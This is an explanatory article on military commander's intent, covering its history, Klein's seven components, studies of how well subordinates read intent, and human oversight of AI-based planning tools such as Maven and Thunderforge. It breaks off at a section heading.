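# Commander's intent and human oversight of automated military planning tools

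## What are commander's intent and automated planning tools?

Commander's intent is a commander's concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which still guides subordinates when the plan fails. The end state is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation is over. An automated planning tool is software that drafts, compares or revises military plans and orders. Many newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. Planning tools do not fire weapons themselves. Commanders still answer for the plans they issue, so they depend on human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what the tool contributes. Oversight is difficult because a plan can be workable and still not be what the commander wanted. Most of the published doctrine and research is American, with less from Britain, Canada, Australia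 and NATO.

### Units, staffs and orders

A US Army brigade has a few thousand soldiers, divided into battalions of several hundred, which are divided into companies of roughly one to two hundred. Each commander turns the mission from above into smaller missions for the units below. Suppose a division wants its second brigade across a river at dawn. The commander of the leading brigade orders a battalion to seize a bridge, and the battalion commander sends one company to clear the near bank and another to hold the far one. The company on the far bank now has to hold a road junction and a row of houses, but the purpose of holding them, to get the second brigade across, was set by the division, several headquarters above.

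Brigade and battalion commanders each have a staff of officers who handle intelligence, operations, supply, personnel and communications. The staff works out the options and details, and the commander decides. A company has no such staff, so its commander plans with a few people and a shorter procedure.

The staff's final product is an operation order, the formal document that turns the chosen course of action into tasks for subordinate units. A course of action is one possible way of carrying out the mission, described in enough detail for the staff to compare it with others. An American order has five paragraphs. "Situation" covers the enemy, neighbouring units and what the higher commanders are trying to do. "Mission" gives the unit's task and the reason for it, usually in one sentence. "Execution" sets out how the unit will fight and who does what. "Sustainment" covers supply and medical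 care, and "command and signal" covers who is in charge and how they will communicate. The commander's intent appears near the top of the execution paragraph, before the tasks. A large headquarters may attach many pages of annexes, but the intent is rarely longer than a paragraph.

### The seven steps of planning

The staff gets to that order by way of the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial guide that quotes Army doctrine, describes it as an iterative method for understanding a mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. It remains the primary planning process for division staffs, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations. The seven steps are:

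1. Receipt of mission. An order or a warning arrives from above. The staff gathers maps, data and the higher headquarters' documents, and the commander decides how to divide the time available.
2. Mission analysis. The staff combs the higher order for tasks, including those that nobody wrote down but that the mission requires. A company told to hold the far bank must first get across. The staff also studies the enemy and the ground and lists limits and shortages. The commander then issues a first version of the intent, with guidance on what sort of options to explore.
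3. Course of action development. The staff generates options, often two or three, and discards any that fail a set of basic tests.
4. Course of action analysis. Officers wargame each option: one side moves, another officer plays the enemy's reaction, and the first side answers.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the options against criteria such as speed, risk or simplicity, and settles on a recommendation.
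6. Course of action approval. The commander picks an option, changes one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to work. After choosing, the commander revises the intent where the wargame has changed the picture.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes and issues the order, and the planners hand over to the people who will run the operation.

Intent therefore exists first as a draft, before there are any options, and then in a revised form once the commander has chosen one. Options are generated, wargamed and compared using the draft.

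The Army's basic tests for an option include feasibility and suitability. A feasible option fits the time, space and resources available, and a suitable one accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance. Software can calculate much of an option's feasibility from distances, march speeds and fuel, but judging suitability requires someone who understands what the commander wants to achieve.

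Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, an introduction to an Army handbook, writes that staffs need time and training to master the process. They are usually short of time. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the time before an operation and leave the rest to its subordinates, who have to make their own plans. Much of the appeal of planning software comes from this shortage of time, because the software does in minutes what takes a staff all night.

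### Where intent came from

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The reformers concluded that a commander in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if free to act on that knowledge. After three wars between 1864 and 1871, the German army wrote the approach into its drill regulations of 1888. Germans came to call it *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics". A superior set a clear goal, provided the resources and a time frame, and let the subordinate choose the method. Subordinates had to act on the situation as they saw it, even if that meant breaking earlier instructions.

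American officers studied the Prussian system closely after those wars. Patterson, in *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 monograph written at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, shows that the Army's first formal doctrine, the Field Service Regulations of 1905, already required commanders to express their intentions. Many soldiers mistakenly date commander's intent in US doctrine to 1982, when a new edition of the Army's *Operations* manual stressed initiative for a possible war against larger Soviet forces. An argument over how to define and apply the idea began that year, and Patterson could still find no definition that the whole Army accepted.

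In the early version of commander's intent, German commanders shared their wider intentions sparingly, partly for security and partly because they feared that too much knowledge would distract subordinates or hurt morale. Eben Swift, the officer who adapted the German order format for American use, went further, writing in 1906 that only the staff need know the commander's future intentions. Staff officers would stand at key points on the battlefield and issue new orders in the commander's name as things changed. Today, commanders send their intent down the chain of command in writing, and subordinates adjust to changes themselves.

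That practice belongs to mission command, an approach in which superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. It cannot work without intent. If the bridge is already down when the battalion arrives, a commander who knows only the task has to stop and ask, while one who knows about the brigade waiting to cross can start looking for a ford. Intent also limits subordinates' freedom, since several companies improvising at once need a common purpose to avoid getting in each other's way. Superiors, in turn, must leave subordinates room to decide. The regulations of 1905 stated that "An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate," and advised against detailed instructions altogether where the situation might change before an order arrived.

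According to the U.S. Army manual, mission command requires competent people who trust one another and share an understanding of the situation. The manual's main example is the armoured "thunder runs" into Baghdad in 2003. General David Perkins, then a brigade commander, attributed their success to clear intent from corps and division. The example illustrates mission command but is weaker evidence that it works, because Perkins took part in the victory and the manual quoting him recommends the method.

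### What planning tools do

Automated planning tools carry out parts of the seven steps. The fullest public list of what the US military wants from such a tool comes from Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's outreach office to Silicon Valley. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) sets out the requirements. The software should summarise large volumes of planning material and find patterns and relationships in it, which is mostly mission analysis. It should also draft operation plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Other tools generate courses of action or extract the tasks from a higher headquarters' order.

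A tool can also critique a plan. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, quoting the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work with some independence) that examine a war plan from the perspective of different military domains and flag weaknesses the human planners have missed. This is arguably safer than having a tool write the plan, since the staff must already have a plan of its own.

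Automated planning tools are not autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Rules for such weapons focus on the use of force. Bob Stephenson, a senior official at US Indo-Pacific Command, told a conference in March 2026 that his commander insists on human agency in offensive weapons and allows more latitude in defensive ones (Defense One, *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust*, 2026). A planning tool has its effect hours or days before force is used, by shaping which options the commander sees, and only through people who accept its output.

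Planning tools are harder to separate from targeting software. Maven Smart System, a platform built by the company Palantir, is mainly an intelligence and targeting system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a sequence in which computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite imagery, a user selects one, the software ranks the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, and the user orders the strike. Officials sometimes call that pairing of target and weapon a "course of action", though it is much smaller than the courses of action a brigade staff compares. But the same platform can also be used for planning. Palantir lists deliberate planning among Maven's six basic capabilities, and the platform includes language-model assistants that work on documents users upload.

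### How widely armed forces use them in late 2026

Maven is the most widespread platform with planning functions. NATO (2026) announced that its version had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. The alliance's Joint Warfare Centre carried the statement on 12 August, which may be why the milestone is sometimes given the later date. The phrase describes the software, which NATO's communications agency confirmed met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the command that runs the alliance's military operations. A separate board cleared it for the classified network. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November 2026, uses the term "initial operating capability" instead, but NATO's own statement is the better authority on this point.

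It is unclear how much NATO staffs use Maven for planning. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, NATO singled out its use for automated scripting and the opposing force's responses, which have more to do with running an exercise than with writing the alliance's plans. The deputy commander of one NATO headquarters told Janes (2026) in March that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Forces News reports that everyone in Allied Command Operations now has access, but the American colonel in charge of the rollout complains of a "frozen middle" of officers who prefer to keep using PowerPoint.

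The American figures are bigger and no easier to interpret. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven has over 50,000 users. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, but only by extending Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. By September, Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Neither user count separates people who write plans from people who look for targets or just watch the map. Nor does Stanley's figure of more than 1.2 million users for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service.

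Thunderforge was meant to be the dedicated planning tool. In March 2025 DIU gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, and named Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first recipients. Defense One (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command intended to bring the tool into the second half of its Pacific Sentry exercise that spring. The command tried some of the functions in a tabletop exercise in June. *IEEE Spectrum* still described the project as in its early stages.

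Thunderforge's current status is unclear. Paparo (2026), in *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, the commander's April statement to the Senate, mentions a supply-planning tool developed with DIU and AI assistants for the command's shared map of operations. Stanley told the House in May that his office and European Command were developing an "agentic" project for decision-making, and that Indo-Pacific Command was co-leading another, Agent Network. Neither official mentions Thunderforge, which may have ended or continued under another name. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says Agent Network will run "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. If the project delivers that, planning and targeting software will become even less separate.

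The models behind these tools can also change quickly. In early 2026, after Indo-Pacific Command had spread AI through its headquarters, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using models from one supplier, Anthropic. Defense One reported that the command was hurrying to make its work independent of any single model. Officers who have learned what errors one model tends to make when interpreting orders may find that its replacement makes different ones.

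### Three ways for a plan to go wrong

When a plan disappoints, it helps to know which of three things has happened, because different people are in a position to notice each.

A course of action is viable if it could be carried out with the forces, time and conditions available. If a battalion needs six hours to reach a bridge and has four, the plan is not viable, whatever its purpose. A logistics officer with a map can find this error, and often a simulation can too.

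A plan can also be carried out in full and still miss the commander's intent. Suppose the battalion completes every task in the order and takes the bridge on time, but its artillery barrage leaves the span too weak for tanks, so the second brigade is still on the wrong side of the river. This is a departure from intent, which is a plan or action that fails the commander's purpose, end state or limits, whether or not it follows the written plan. Checks on timing and fuel will pass such a plan. To catch the problem, a reader has to compare the plan with the commander's purpose and understand that purpose well enough to see that a damaged bridge defeats it.

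Finally, the commander may have stated the intent badly. Suppose the commander wrote about controlling the river line but left out the dawn crossing. The staff, or the software, might then reasonably block the far road with mines and wire against a counterattack. Bad wording long predates computers. Swift and his German models regarded poorly written orders as a serious problem, according to Patterson, and staff officers on the spot who knew the commander's mind were a partial remedy. Comparing the plan with the written intent won't reveal the mistake, because the two agree, so someone has to ask the commander what the bridge is for.

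## What must a subordinate know to understand intent in detail?

A battalion commander can repeat the brigade's intent word for word and still not understand it well enough to spot a bad plan. In another invented example, the enemy has cut off a garrison in a town across a river, and a brigade has to relieve it by 18:00. The brigade's tanks will start crossing the river at 09:00, so the brigade commander orders a battalion to take the bridge by 06:00. Nobody may hit the hospital beside the bridge. A battalion commander who hears only "take the bridge by 06:00" could obey the order and still shell defenders dug in beside the hospital.

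### Klein's seven components

Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, broke intent into its parts in the early 1990s. He and his colleagues collected 35 intent statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the National Training Center, the US Army's training ground in the Californian desert. Seven Army officers helped to analyse them. Each had more than 20 years' service and had run operations for both a battalion and a brigade. As Stewart (2009) reports in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, a Canadian review of research on intent, Klein arrived at seven components. With a few more invented details, the bridge example has something for each:

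1. Purpose of the mission, meaning the higher-level goals. The tanks have to relieve the garrison by 18:00.
2. Mission objective and desired outcome. By 06:00 the battalion holds both ends of the bridge, and the span will still bear tanks.
3. Plan sequence. One company crosses upstream in boats during the night and attacks the far end while another attacks the near end. Engineers then clear and inspect the bridge, and the tanks cross.
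4. Rationale for the plan. The enemy has wired the bridge with explosives and will probably blow it up if an attack comes from one side only. The engineers need three hours, which is why the deadline is 06:00 and not 09:00.
5. Key decisions. If the bridge is down, the brigade commander has to decide whether to send the tanks to a ford further south, and needs a report on the span by 07:00 to do so.
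6. Anti-goals, which are outcomes the commander wants avoided even if the mission succeeds. The attack must not damage the hospital.
7. Constraints and considerations. Artillery may not fire within 500 metres of the hospital, and the battalion has boats for only one company.

The artillery ban and the anti-goal both protect the hospital, but the ban covers only artillery. A company could obey it and still set the building on fire with a stray anti-tank missile. A commander who understands that the aim is to protect the hospital can also plan for other risks, such as defenders retreating into the wards once they lose the bridge.

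Knowing the purpose also helps with deadlines. Suppose the battalion must take the bridge by 06:00, engineers then need three hours to work on it, and the tanks need seven hours to get from the bridge to the garrison. If the battalion is on time, the tanks cross at 09:00 and arrive at 16:00, with two hours to spare. If it takes the bridge at 07:00, the tanks cross at 10:00 and still arrive in time, at 17:00. A commander who knows only about the 06:00 deadline might rush a badly prepared attack past the hospital to save an hour that the brigade could spare.

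### What officers write and what they value

Klein divided the 35 statements into blocks that each made a separate point and assigned each block to a component. Thirty-four of the statements described the desired outcome, but only eight gave any higher-level goals. Details of the plan filled more than a third of the text, which Klein thought was too much because the plan appears elsewhere in the order. Anti-goals appeared least often.

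Eight out of 35 is a poor result for purpose, but the setting may partly explain it. Klein suspected that the commanders had little higher purpose to pass on because the exercises included no division or corps activity. Stewart offers another possible explanation, that soldiers with little freedom in how they do a task don't need to know much about its context. The statements alone can't show which explanation is right.

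Two later studies asked officers what they valued instead of reading what they wrote. At an Australian Army experiment in 2000, P. J. Murphy had 76 officers rate each component on a six-point scale from "very low" to "critical". Murphy listed the mission objective separately from the desired outcome because Australian military experts asked for it. In Britain, J. J. Molloy and colleagues surveyed 103 serving personnel, 98 of them from the army, who named their own categories and then rated them. Stewart turned the results of all three studies into rankings, with 1 as the highest:

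| Component | US statements (Klein) | Australian officers (Murphy) | British personnel (Molloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | 1 (joint) | 1 | 2 |
| Desired outcome | 1 (joint) | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose of the mission | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan sequence | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Key decisions | 6 | 5 | no equivalent |
| Constraints | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rationale for the plan | 4 | 7 | no equivalent |
| Anti-goals | 8 | 8 | no equivalent |

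Purpose ranks third for the Australians and fourth for the British, but seventh in the American statements. This gap may not reflect a national difference, because Klein's American ranking is based on how often each component appeared in real orders, while the other two are based on opinions. Officers who rate purpose highly may still forget to write it down. Stewart wanted someone to repeat Klein's count on British and Australian orders before anyone drew firm conclusions. The British answers are also hard to match to Klein's list. Some respondents probably included the rationale and the key decisions under "plan of action", and many were unsure whether "intent" meant one paragraph or the whole order.

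Anti-goals rank low more consistently. American commanders seldom wrote them down, Australian officers rated them last, and the British respondents didn't come up with the category.

In *United in Fact?*, Firth (2003), a British major studying at the US Army's staff college, asked students there and at the British equivalent what mattered most to them as commanders: their designated task, their designated purpose, or the intent they had received from above. He sought replies from 30 officers in each army and received 28 from the British and 27 from the Americans. By Stewart's account, over 80 percent of the British chose intent and none chose the task. About 40 percent of the Americans chose intent, and the rest split roughly evenly between task and purpose.

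In this small survey, 30 percent of the Americans is about eight people. The options also overlap. Purpose is normally part of intent, so an American who chose "purpose" may not have disagreed much with a Briton who chose "intent". The Americans who put the task first are harder to explain away, and Firth was concerned about them. In the bridge example, they are the officers most likely to attack on time but leave the tanks without a bridge to cross.

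### How armed forces define intent

The U.S. Army now asks for most of what Klein found missing. Its 2019 manual tells commanders to describe the operation's broader purpose, not just repeat the reason in the mission statement. They may add the conditions that define the end state and the "key tasks" that the force as a whole must do to reach it, such as controlling a piece of ground. They should also give the purpose of each key task, which covers some of Klein's rationale.

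US Marines state intent as a purpose, a method and an end state. In a short example in the *Marine Corps Gazette* (2001), the purpose is to restore a fictional country's border. The method is to move through gaps in the enemy's positions and attack two armoured brigades and two artillery regiments. In the end state, the enemy force is defeated and the Marines are on the border, prepared to continue into enemy territory "if directed". That phrase is a constraint, since it implies that nobody should cross the border without orders. The example does not give a reason for the method, though, or list anything to avoid.

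In Stouffer and Farley's collection *Command Intent* (2008), Colonel Bernd Horn describes the Canadian version as a statement of the desired end state and acceptable risk. A battalion commander running late at the bridge would badly want to know the acceptable risk, because it affects how many casualties to accept to save an hour. The British Army's field manual, as quoted by the British military website Wavell Room (2021), describes intent at its simplest as a statement of the outcome. NATO's joint doctrine had an annex on intent by 1996, and the current American manual implements a NATO agreement on commanding allied land forces. None of the national definitions above explicitly includes anti-goals or key decisions.

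Some officers doubt that intent needs its own paragraph. *Short Bursts*, a 2025 article in the *Canadian Army Journal*, argues that the separate paragraph is recent and that armies used to manage without it. The Canadian staff manual of 1991 listed only a "general outline" under the execution heading. By 2007, Canadian doctrine required commanders to develop a statement of intent personally.

Scace (1996), in *The Operational Commander's Intent*, takes the opposite view. He examined General MacArthur's 1944 order for the invasion of the Philippines, which gave tasks and purposes but no separate intent. MacArthur's forces were to seize objectives in the islands and build bases there for later operations. Scace wrote the intent paragraph he thought was missing, covering how the enemy would probably react, what each service should do, how vulnerable the landing force was, and what should follow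 the landing. He suggests that with this paragraph, Admiral Halsey might not have gone after the Japanese carriers and left the landing exposed.

This is speculation, and Halsey answered to Admiral Nimitz rather than to MacArthur. Much of Scace's paragraph is also plan detail, and Klein had already found too much of that. But Scace is right that "seize this in order to build that" leaves out a lot. MacArthur did not say in his order that protecting the landing mattered more than sinking ships.

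Unfortunately, every addition makes the statement longer. The *Gazette* criticizes Marine commanders who wrote several pages, in which their staffs struggled to find the purpose. A British article in Wavell Room argues that modern intent paragraphs confuse junior commanders in particular. Klein's larger set of 97 American statements ranged from 21 to 484 words. The U.S. Army manual suggests that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Klein accepted that commanders could leave out components that weren't worth the space. His list is therefore more useful for checking whether a subordinate has understood the intent than as a form for the commander to fill in.

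### Why two levels up?

Armies that practise mission command commonly expect officers to understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. British training doctrine, as Molloy quotes it, applies this to non-commissioned officers too, and calls for everyone to be trained to command at least one level above their own. Under the U.S. Army manual, each commander's intent should fit within the intent of the commander two levels up and be easy for soldiers two levels down to remember and understand.

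In the bridge example, a company commander's immediate superior is the battalion commander, who wants the bridge so that the tanks can cross. The brigade commander, two levels up, wants to relieve the garrison by 18:00. Suppose the enemy blows up the bridge at 05:45, when one company is already on the far bank. The battalion's intent no longer helps that company, because there is no bridge left to capture. If the company's commander knows the brigade's intent, the company can go to the far side of the ford and hold it for the tanks.

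The battalion commander needs to know why the division, two levels up, wants to relieve the garrison. It might want the soldiers back, or it might want to keep the airfield they are defending. A successful breakout from the town would achieve the first aim but be a disaster for the second, even though the brigade could say that it had relieved the garrison on time.

Officers can include too much of their superiors' intent in their own. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the US Army's observations from training, found that company commanders were trying to support the levels above them by copying their intent. Battalion and brigade statements were often already long and dealt with matters beyond a company's reach, so the company statements became long briefings. The company at the bridge needs only the garrison, the time and the hospital from the brigade, and these would fit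 in a sentence.

### Explicit, implicit and common intent

Even a good statement relies on knowledge that the commander assumes the reader already has. Two Canadian defence researchers, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, built a theory of command around this. They distinguish explicit intent, which the commander states in writing or aloud, from implicit intent, which the commander leaves unsaid but expects others to understand. They define common intent as all shared explicit intent plus the shared implicit intent that is relevant to the operation.

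Pigeau and McCann picture intent as an iceberg or pyramid. The explicit part is the small tip, and below it are layers of personal, military and cultural expectations. In the bridge example, the explicit part is "take the bridge by 06:00". The battalion commander may know from personal experience that this brigade commander hates frontal attacks. Military training teaches that a captured bridge may be wired with explosives. The battalion commander would probably have understood from the wider culture and the law that shelling a hospital is wrong, even if the order hadn't mentioned it.

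The pyramid is a useful picture, but there is little evidence for its exact shape. In another chapter of Stouffer and Farley's collection, Bryant, Blais and Baranski point out that nobody has shown that the layers differ in influence in such an orderly way. The layers are also hard to separate. An officer's reluctance to fire near a hospital could come from upbringing, legal training or a bad experience on an earlier tour. Bryant and colleagues also warn against circular reasoning. If good command is defined as having common intent, researchers can't use good command as proof that common intent works. They need to measure the two separately.

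Pigeau and McCann (2006), in *The Operational Art*, argue that explicit intent spreads mainly through conversation about the mission, and implicit intent through socialisation, as people train and work together. A staff officer who joined the headquarters last week has read the same order as everyone else but has little of the implicit intent, and software that receives only the written order has even less.

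Pigeau and McCann argue that shared knowledge isn't enough. Subordinates also need comparable reasoning ability, because they have to work out what the intent implies in situations the commander never discussed. And they need a similar commitment to the mission. A subordinate who resents the task can pretend not to understand it and follow only the letter of the order, as civilian workers do in a work-to-rule. Pigeau and McCann conclude that complete common intent is probably impossible, since it would require a unit of clones of the commander.

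Commanders seem to adjust for this over time. Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior officers with coalition experience to graph how much effort they put into making their intent clear during a year-long operation. Most drew a high line for the first four to six months and then a marked decline towards the end. Pigeau and McCann think the commanders relaxed as they gained confidence that subordinates understood what the commanders had left unsaid. That is plausible, but the graphs were drawn from memory and record only what the commanders felt, so they don't show whether the subordinates had understood.

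### A boundary or a single answer?

Suppose the company crossing upstream finds an unguarded railway bridge strong enough for tanks. The company commander could take that bridge instead. Whether this would be within the brigade commander's intent depends on what intent is.

Pigeau and McCann treat intent as a boundary around acceptable solutions. They start from every possible solution to a military problem and remove those that are illegal, unethical or unprofessional. The commander's intent narrows the rest to a smaller set, and subordinates have to find one solution within it. On this view the railway bridge is probably a good answer, provided the tanks can reach it, cross it and get to the garrison by 18:00 without endangering the hospital. Shelling the defenders out of the hospital grounds is outside the boundary, even though it would secure the right bridge on time.

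Other officers take intent to mean the one solution the commander has in mind. On this view, a good subordinate does what the commander would have done. If the brigade commander has only pictured tanks on the road bridge, a subordinate who chooses the railway bridge has made a mistake. Stewart thinks an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, an American officer and researcher, rested on this assumption, because it asked battalion commanders to compare their subordinates' decisions with the ones they had expected.

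Stewart borrows the names "problem bounding" and "problem solving" for these approaches from two American scholars of command, David Alberts and Richard Hayes. They associated bounding with the British and solving with the US Army, and noted that directives in bounding armies were often a third as long. Stewart thinks the studies by Klein, Firth and Shattuck give their idea some support, but he does not call it proof. General Wesley Clark's experience also fits. Clark thought the difference between the British and American approaches contributed to his quarrel with his British subordinate in Kosovo, General Sir Michael Jackson, and wrote that the American military aspired to the British model but seldom attained it.

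American doctrine now agrees with the British view. The U.S. Army manual describes intent as the boundaries within which subordinates may use their initiative, and adds that a shared view of a problem does not require "identical solutions". The studies Stewart reviewed are all older than the manual, so they cannot show whether American officers follow it.

Stewart doesn't consider either approach superior. Treating intent as a pointer makes it easier to coordinate. If the engineers, the traffic police and the tanks are all heading for the road bridge, a company that unexpectedly chooses a different bridge may cause a three-hour traffic jam. But subordinates also stop looking for better answers. Treating intent as a boundary leaves them free to look, but they have to know where the boundary is, which takes more training and trust. Stewart quotes a general with long experience of coalitions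 who thought that using mission command with people who don't understand it was likely to end in chaos.

It is also unclear whether a subordinate may abandon the explicit part of the order altogether. The railway bridge serves the purpose, but the brigade commander named a different one. The Prussian tradition would have allowed the substitution. Stewart retells a story about a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following his superior's direction and defended himself by saying he had been taught to treat such orders as the king's own. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had promoted him because "he believed you would know when not to obey his orders."

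### What the order usually leaves out

A brigade commander who used the American format might write something like this:

> The purpose is to open a crossing for the brigade. The key tasks are to seize the bridge, clear the far bank, and pass the tanks through from 09:00. In the end state, the bridge is secure by 06:00, the enemy cannot interfere with the crossing, and the brigade is ready to continue east.

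This paragraph gives the objective, the outcome and an outline of the plan, the components Klein found most often. But "to open a crossing" mostly repeats the task. Like 27 of Klein's 35 statements, the paragraph omits the higher goal, in this case the garrison. It also omits the 18:00 deadline, so the battalion commander can't tell how much an hour's delay would matter.

The statement also leaves out the hospital. The order may well include it on a list of places the artillery must not hit, but someone planning an infantry attack might never read that list. The statement doesn't explain the three-hour gap before the tanks cross, either. A staff officer trying to save time could decide that the gap is slack, move the attack to 08:00 and leave the engineers one hour to do three hours' work. The statement also doesn't mention the decision about the ford, so the battalion has no reason to hurry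 with its report on the span.

Other details are missing because they seemed too obvious to write down. "Bridge secure" ought to mean that the bridge can carry tanks, and most officers would read it that way. A real commander's assumptions may be harder to guess. According to Scace, before the 1991 Gulf War, planners at the US VII Corps read the theatre commander's intent as an instruction to attack Iraq's Republican Guard directly and destroy it, and planned accordingly. During the operation, the commander ordered the corps to speed up, although it was already ahead of schedule. He had wanted a faster operation than the one they planned, but he hadn't explained in his statement how he expected the corps to move.

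A line about speed would have helped VII Corps, and a line about the hospital would help the battalion, but commanders can't list every anti-goal. Pigeau and McCann note that unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones, so telling people what not to do takes a long time, and orders concentrate on what the commander wants. Stewart suggests, in his chapter of *Command Intent*, that recognising what the commander does not want may therefore depend more on implicit intent. At the bridge, the brigade commander can name the hospital, but has to rely on the battalion to realise that it shouldn't park its ammunition trucks beside the hospital either.

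## How often do subordinates read intent correctly?

Subordinates often misread intent, even with the order in front of them and a week to study it. In Lawrence Shattuck's experiment, company commanders reacted to surprises as their battalion commanders wanted in only a third to a half of cases. These figures matter when judging a planning tool that sometimes misreads the commander, because a captain doing the same work would sometimes misread the commander too.

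### Shattuck's 32 episodes

Four active US Army battalions took part in the experiment, including two tank battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real National Training Center scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander. Nobody told the company commanders that the experiment was about intent.

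An investigator then read the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) calls these anomalies. In the first, the company could not carry out its task but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the second, the company finished its task with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the battalion's written intent gave enough information to deal with both. Sixteen company commanders faced two surprises each, for a total of 32 episodes.

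The battalion commanders first said how they expected each company to respond to the surprises. The company commanders then reasoned aloud about the same surprises on video. Finally, the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged each response against their own. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers and commented on how each battalion handled intent.

The battalion commanders counted 17 of the 32 responses as matches, or 53 percent. The researchers thought this was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had decided to stay put, as the battalion commander wanted, but only after misreading the information. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 matches remain, or 34 percent.

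These percentages are rough. Even if the 32 episodes had been independent, a 95 percent confidence interval around the 34 percent would run from about 20 to 52 percent. But they weren't, because each company commander supplied two of them and each battalion commander judged eight. One unusually strict battalion commander could have changed the total considerably. Shattuck also chose moments when the written plan had stopped being useful. Company commanders presumably do better when the plan holds, since they can follow it.

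### How the company commanders reasoned

The company commanders who matched first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who didn't match generally didn't mention the battalion commander's intent.

Some of them also had other problems. One wanted to move his company to a new position when there wasn't time, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way. A few refused to act until they had more information. Others received reports about the enemy but reasoned as if they hadn't. Some stuck to their assigned task even when a crisis in a neighbouring sector threatened the whole battalion's goal. Commanders also disagreed about vocabulary. If one thinks "delay" means giving up ground slowly to gain time and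 the other doesn't, they will understand the order differently, even if it is well written.

Shattuck and Woods note that earlier research on nuclear power plants found two similar kinds of error. Some operators kept following a rule that no longer fitted the situation, and others improvised without knowing enough to do it well.

Several of the company commanders' mistakes were not misreadings of intent. The captain who ran out of time may have known exactly what the battalion commander wanted and misjudged how fast a company moves. Stewart argues in his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's collection that a subordinate can choose the right action without fully understanding the intent, or understand it and still choose badly. The 34 percent figure therefore reflects both understanding and tactical skill. A combined measure is adequate for an army that only wants to know whether officers or software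 make better decisions, but an army that wants to improve either of them needs to know whether understanding or skill was at fault.

Time served under the battalion commander made no visible difference, although it ranged from one week to 21 months. This is surprising if people pick up implicit intent by working together, as Pigeau and McCann argue. But a sample of 16 officers can reveal only a strong effect, and officers can serve together for a long time without talking much about how they make decisions.

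### Does a mismatch mean a misreading?

Stewart objects that the battalion commanders checked whether each response matched the one they had expected, when they should have asked whether it lay within their intent. Shattuck's method could count a company's decision to seize the unguarded railway bridge as a mismatch just because the battalion commander had expected the company to hold the ford.

The three responses "along the right lines" may have been of this kind. Stewart suggests that the battalion commanders recognised them as acceptable, though not what they had in mind. Counting them as correct gives 14 correct readings out of 32, or 44 percent. Stewart also wonders how many of the 15 responses that the commanders rejected were within their intent. If all of them were, only the three lucky matches would count as failures and the figure would be 91 percent. That is hardly believable,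 given the captain who had no time for his manoeuvre and the ones who ignored a crisis next door. But Shattuck and Woods don't count how many of the 15 were such clear failures, and the true figure could be well above 34 percent.

Shattuck and Woods partly agree with Stewart. They write that intent should "illuminate and bound a Solution Space" in which subordinates are free to act, and they criticise statements that prescribe a single path. They also want subordinates to respond as the commander would if the commander could see what they see, and their scoring follows this idea more than the first.

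A study that met the objection would ask the commander two questions about each response: "Is this what you expected?" and "Would this achieve your purpose within your limits?" The commander should write down those limits before seeing any responses, to avoid the temptation to stretch them for a captain who sounds confident. The researchers would also need the subordinates' reasons, to identify answers that were right by luck. Stewart adds a test of whether subordinates can tell courses of action within the commander's intent from those outside it.

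In the same chapter, Stewart describes a simpler proposal by Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo, which they had not yet tried. A senior commander would read subordinates' orders and answer one question: "Do these orders use the available forces to best serve my intent?" This leaves subordinates free to find their own solution, although the word "best" could lead a strict commander to reject a good plan because a slightly better one exists.

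Researchers could run the same test on a planning tool. They could give it the battalion order and the surprise, mix its answers with the company commanders' answers, and have the battalion commander judge them all without knowing the source of each.

### Ranking the same options

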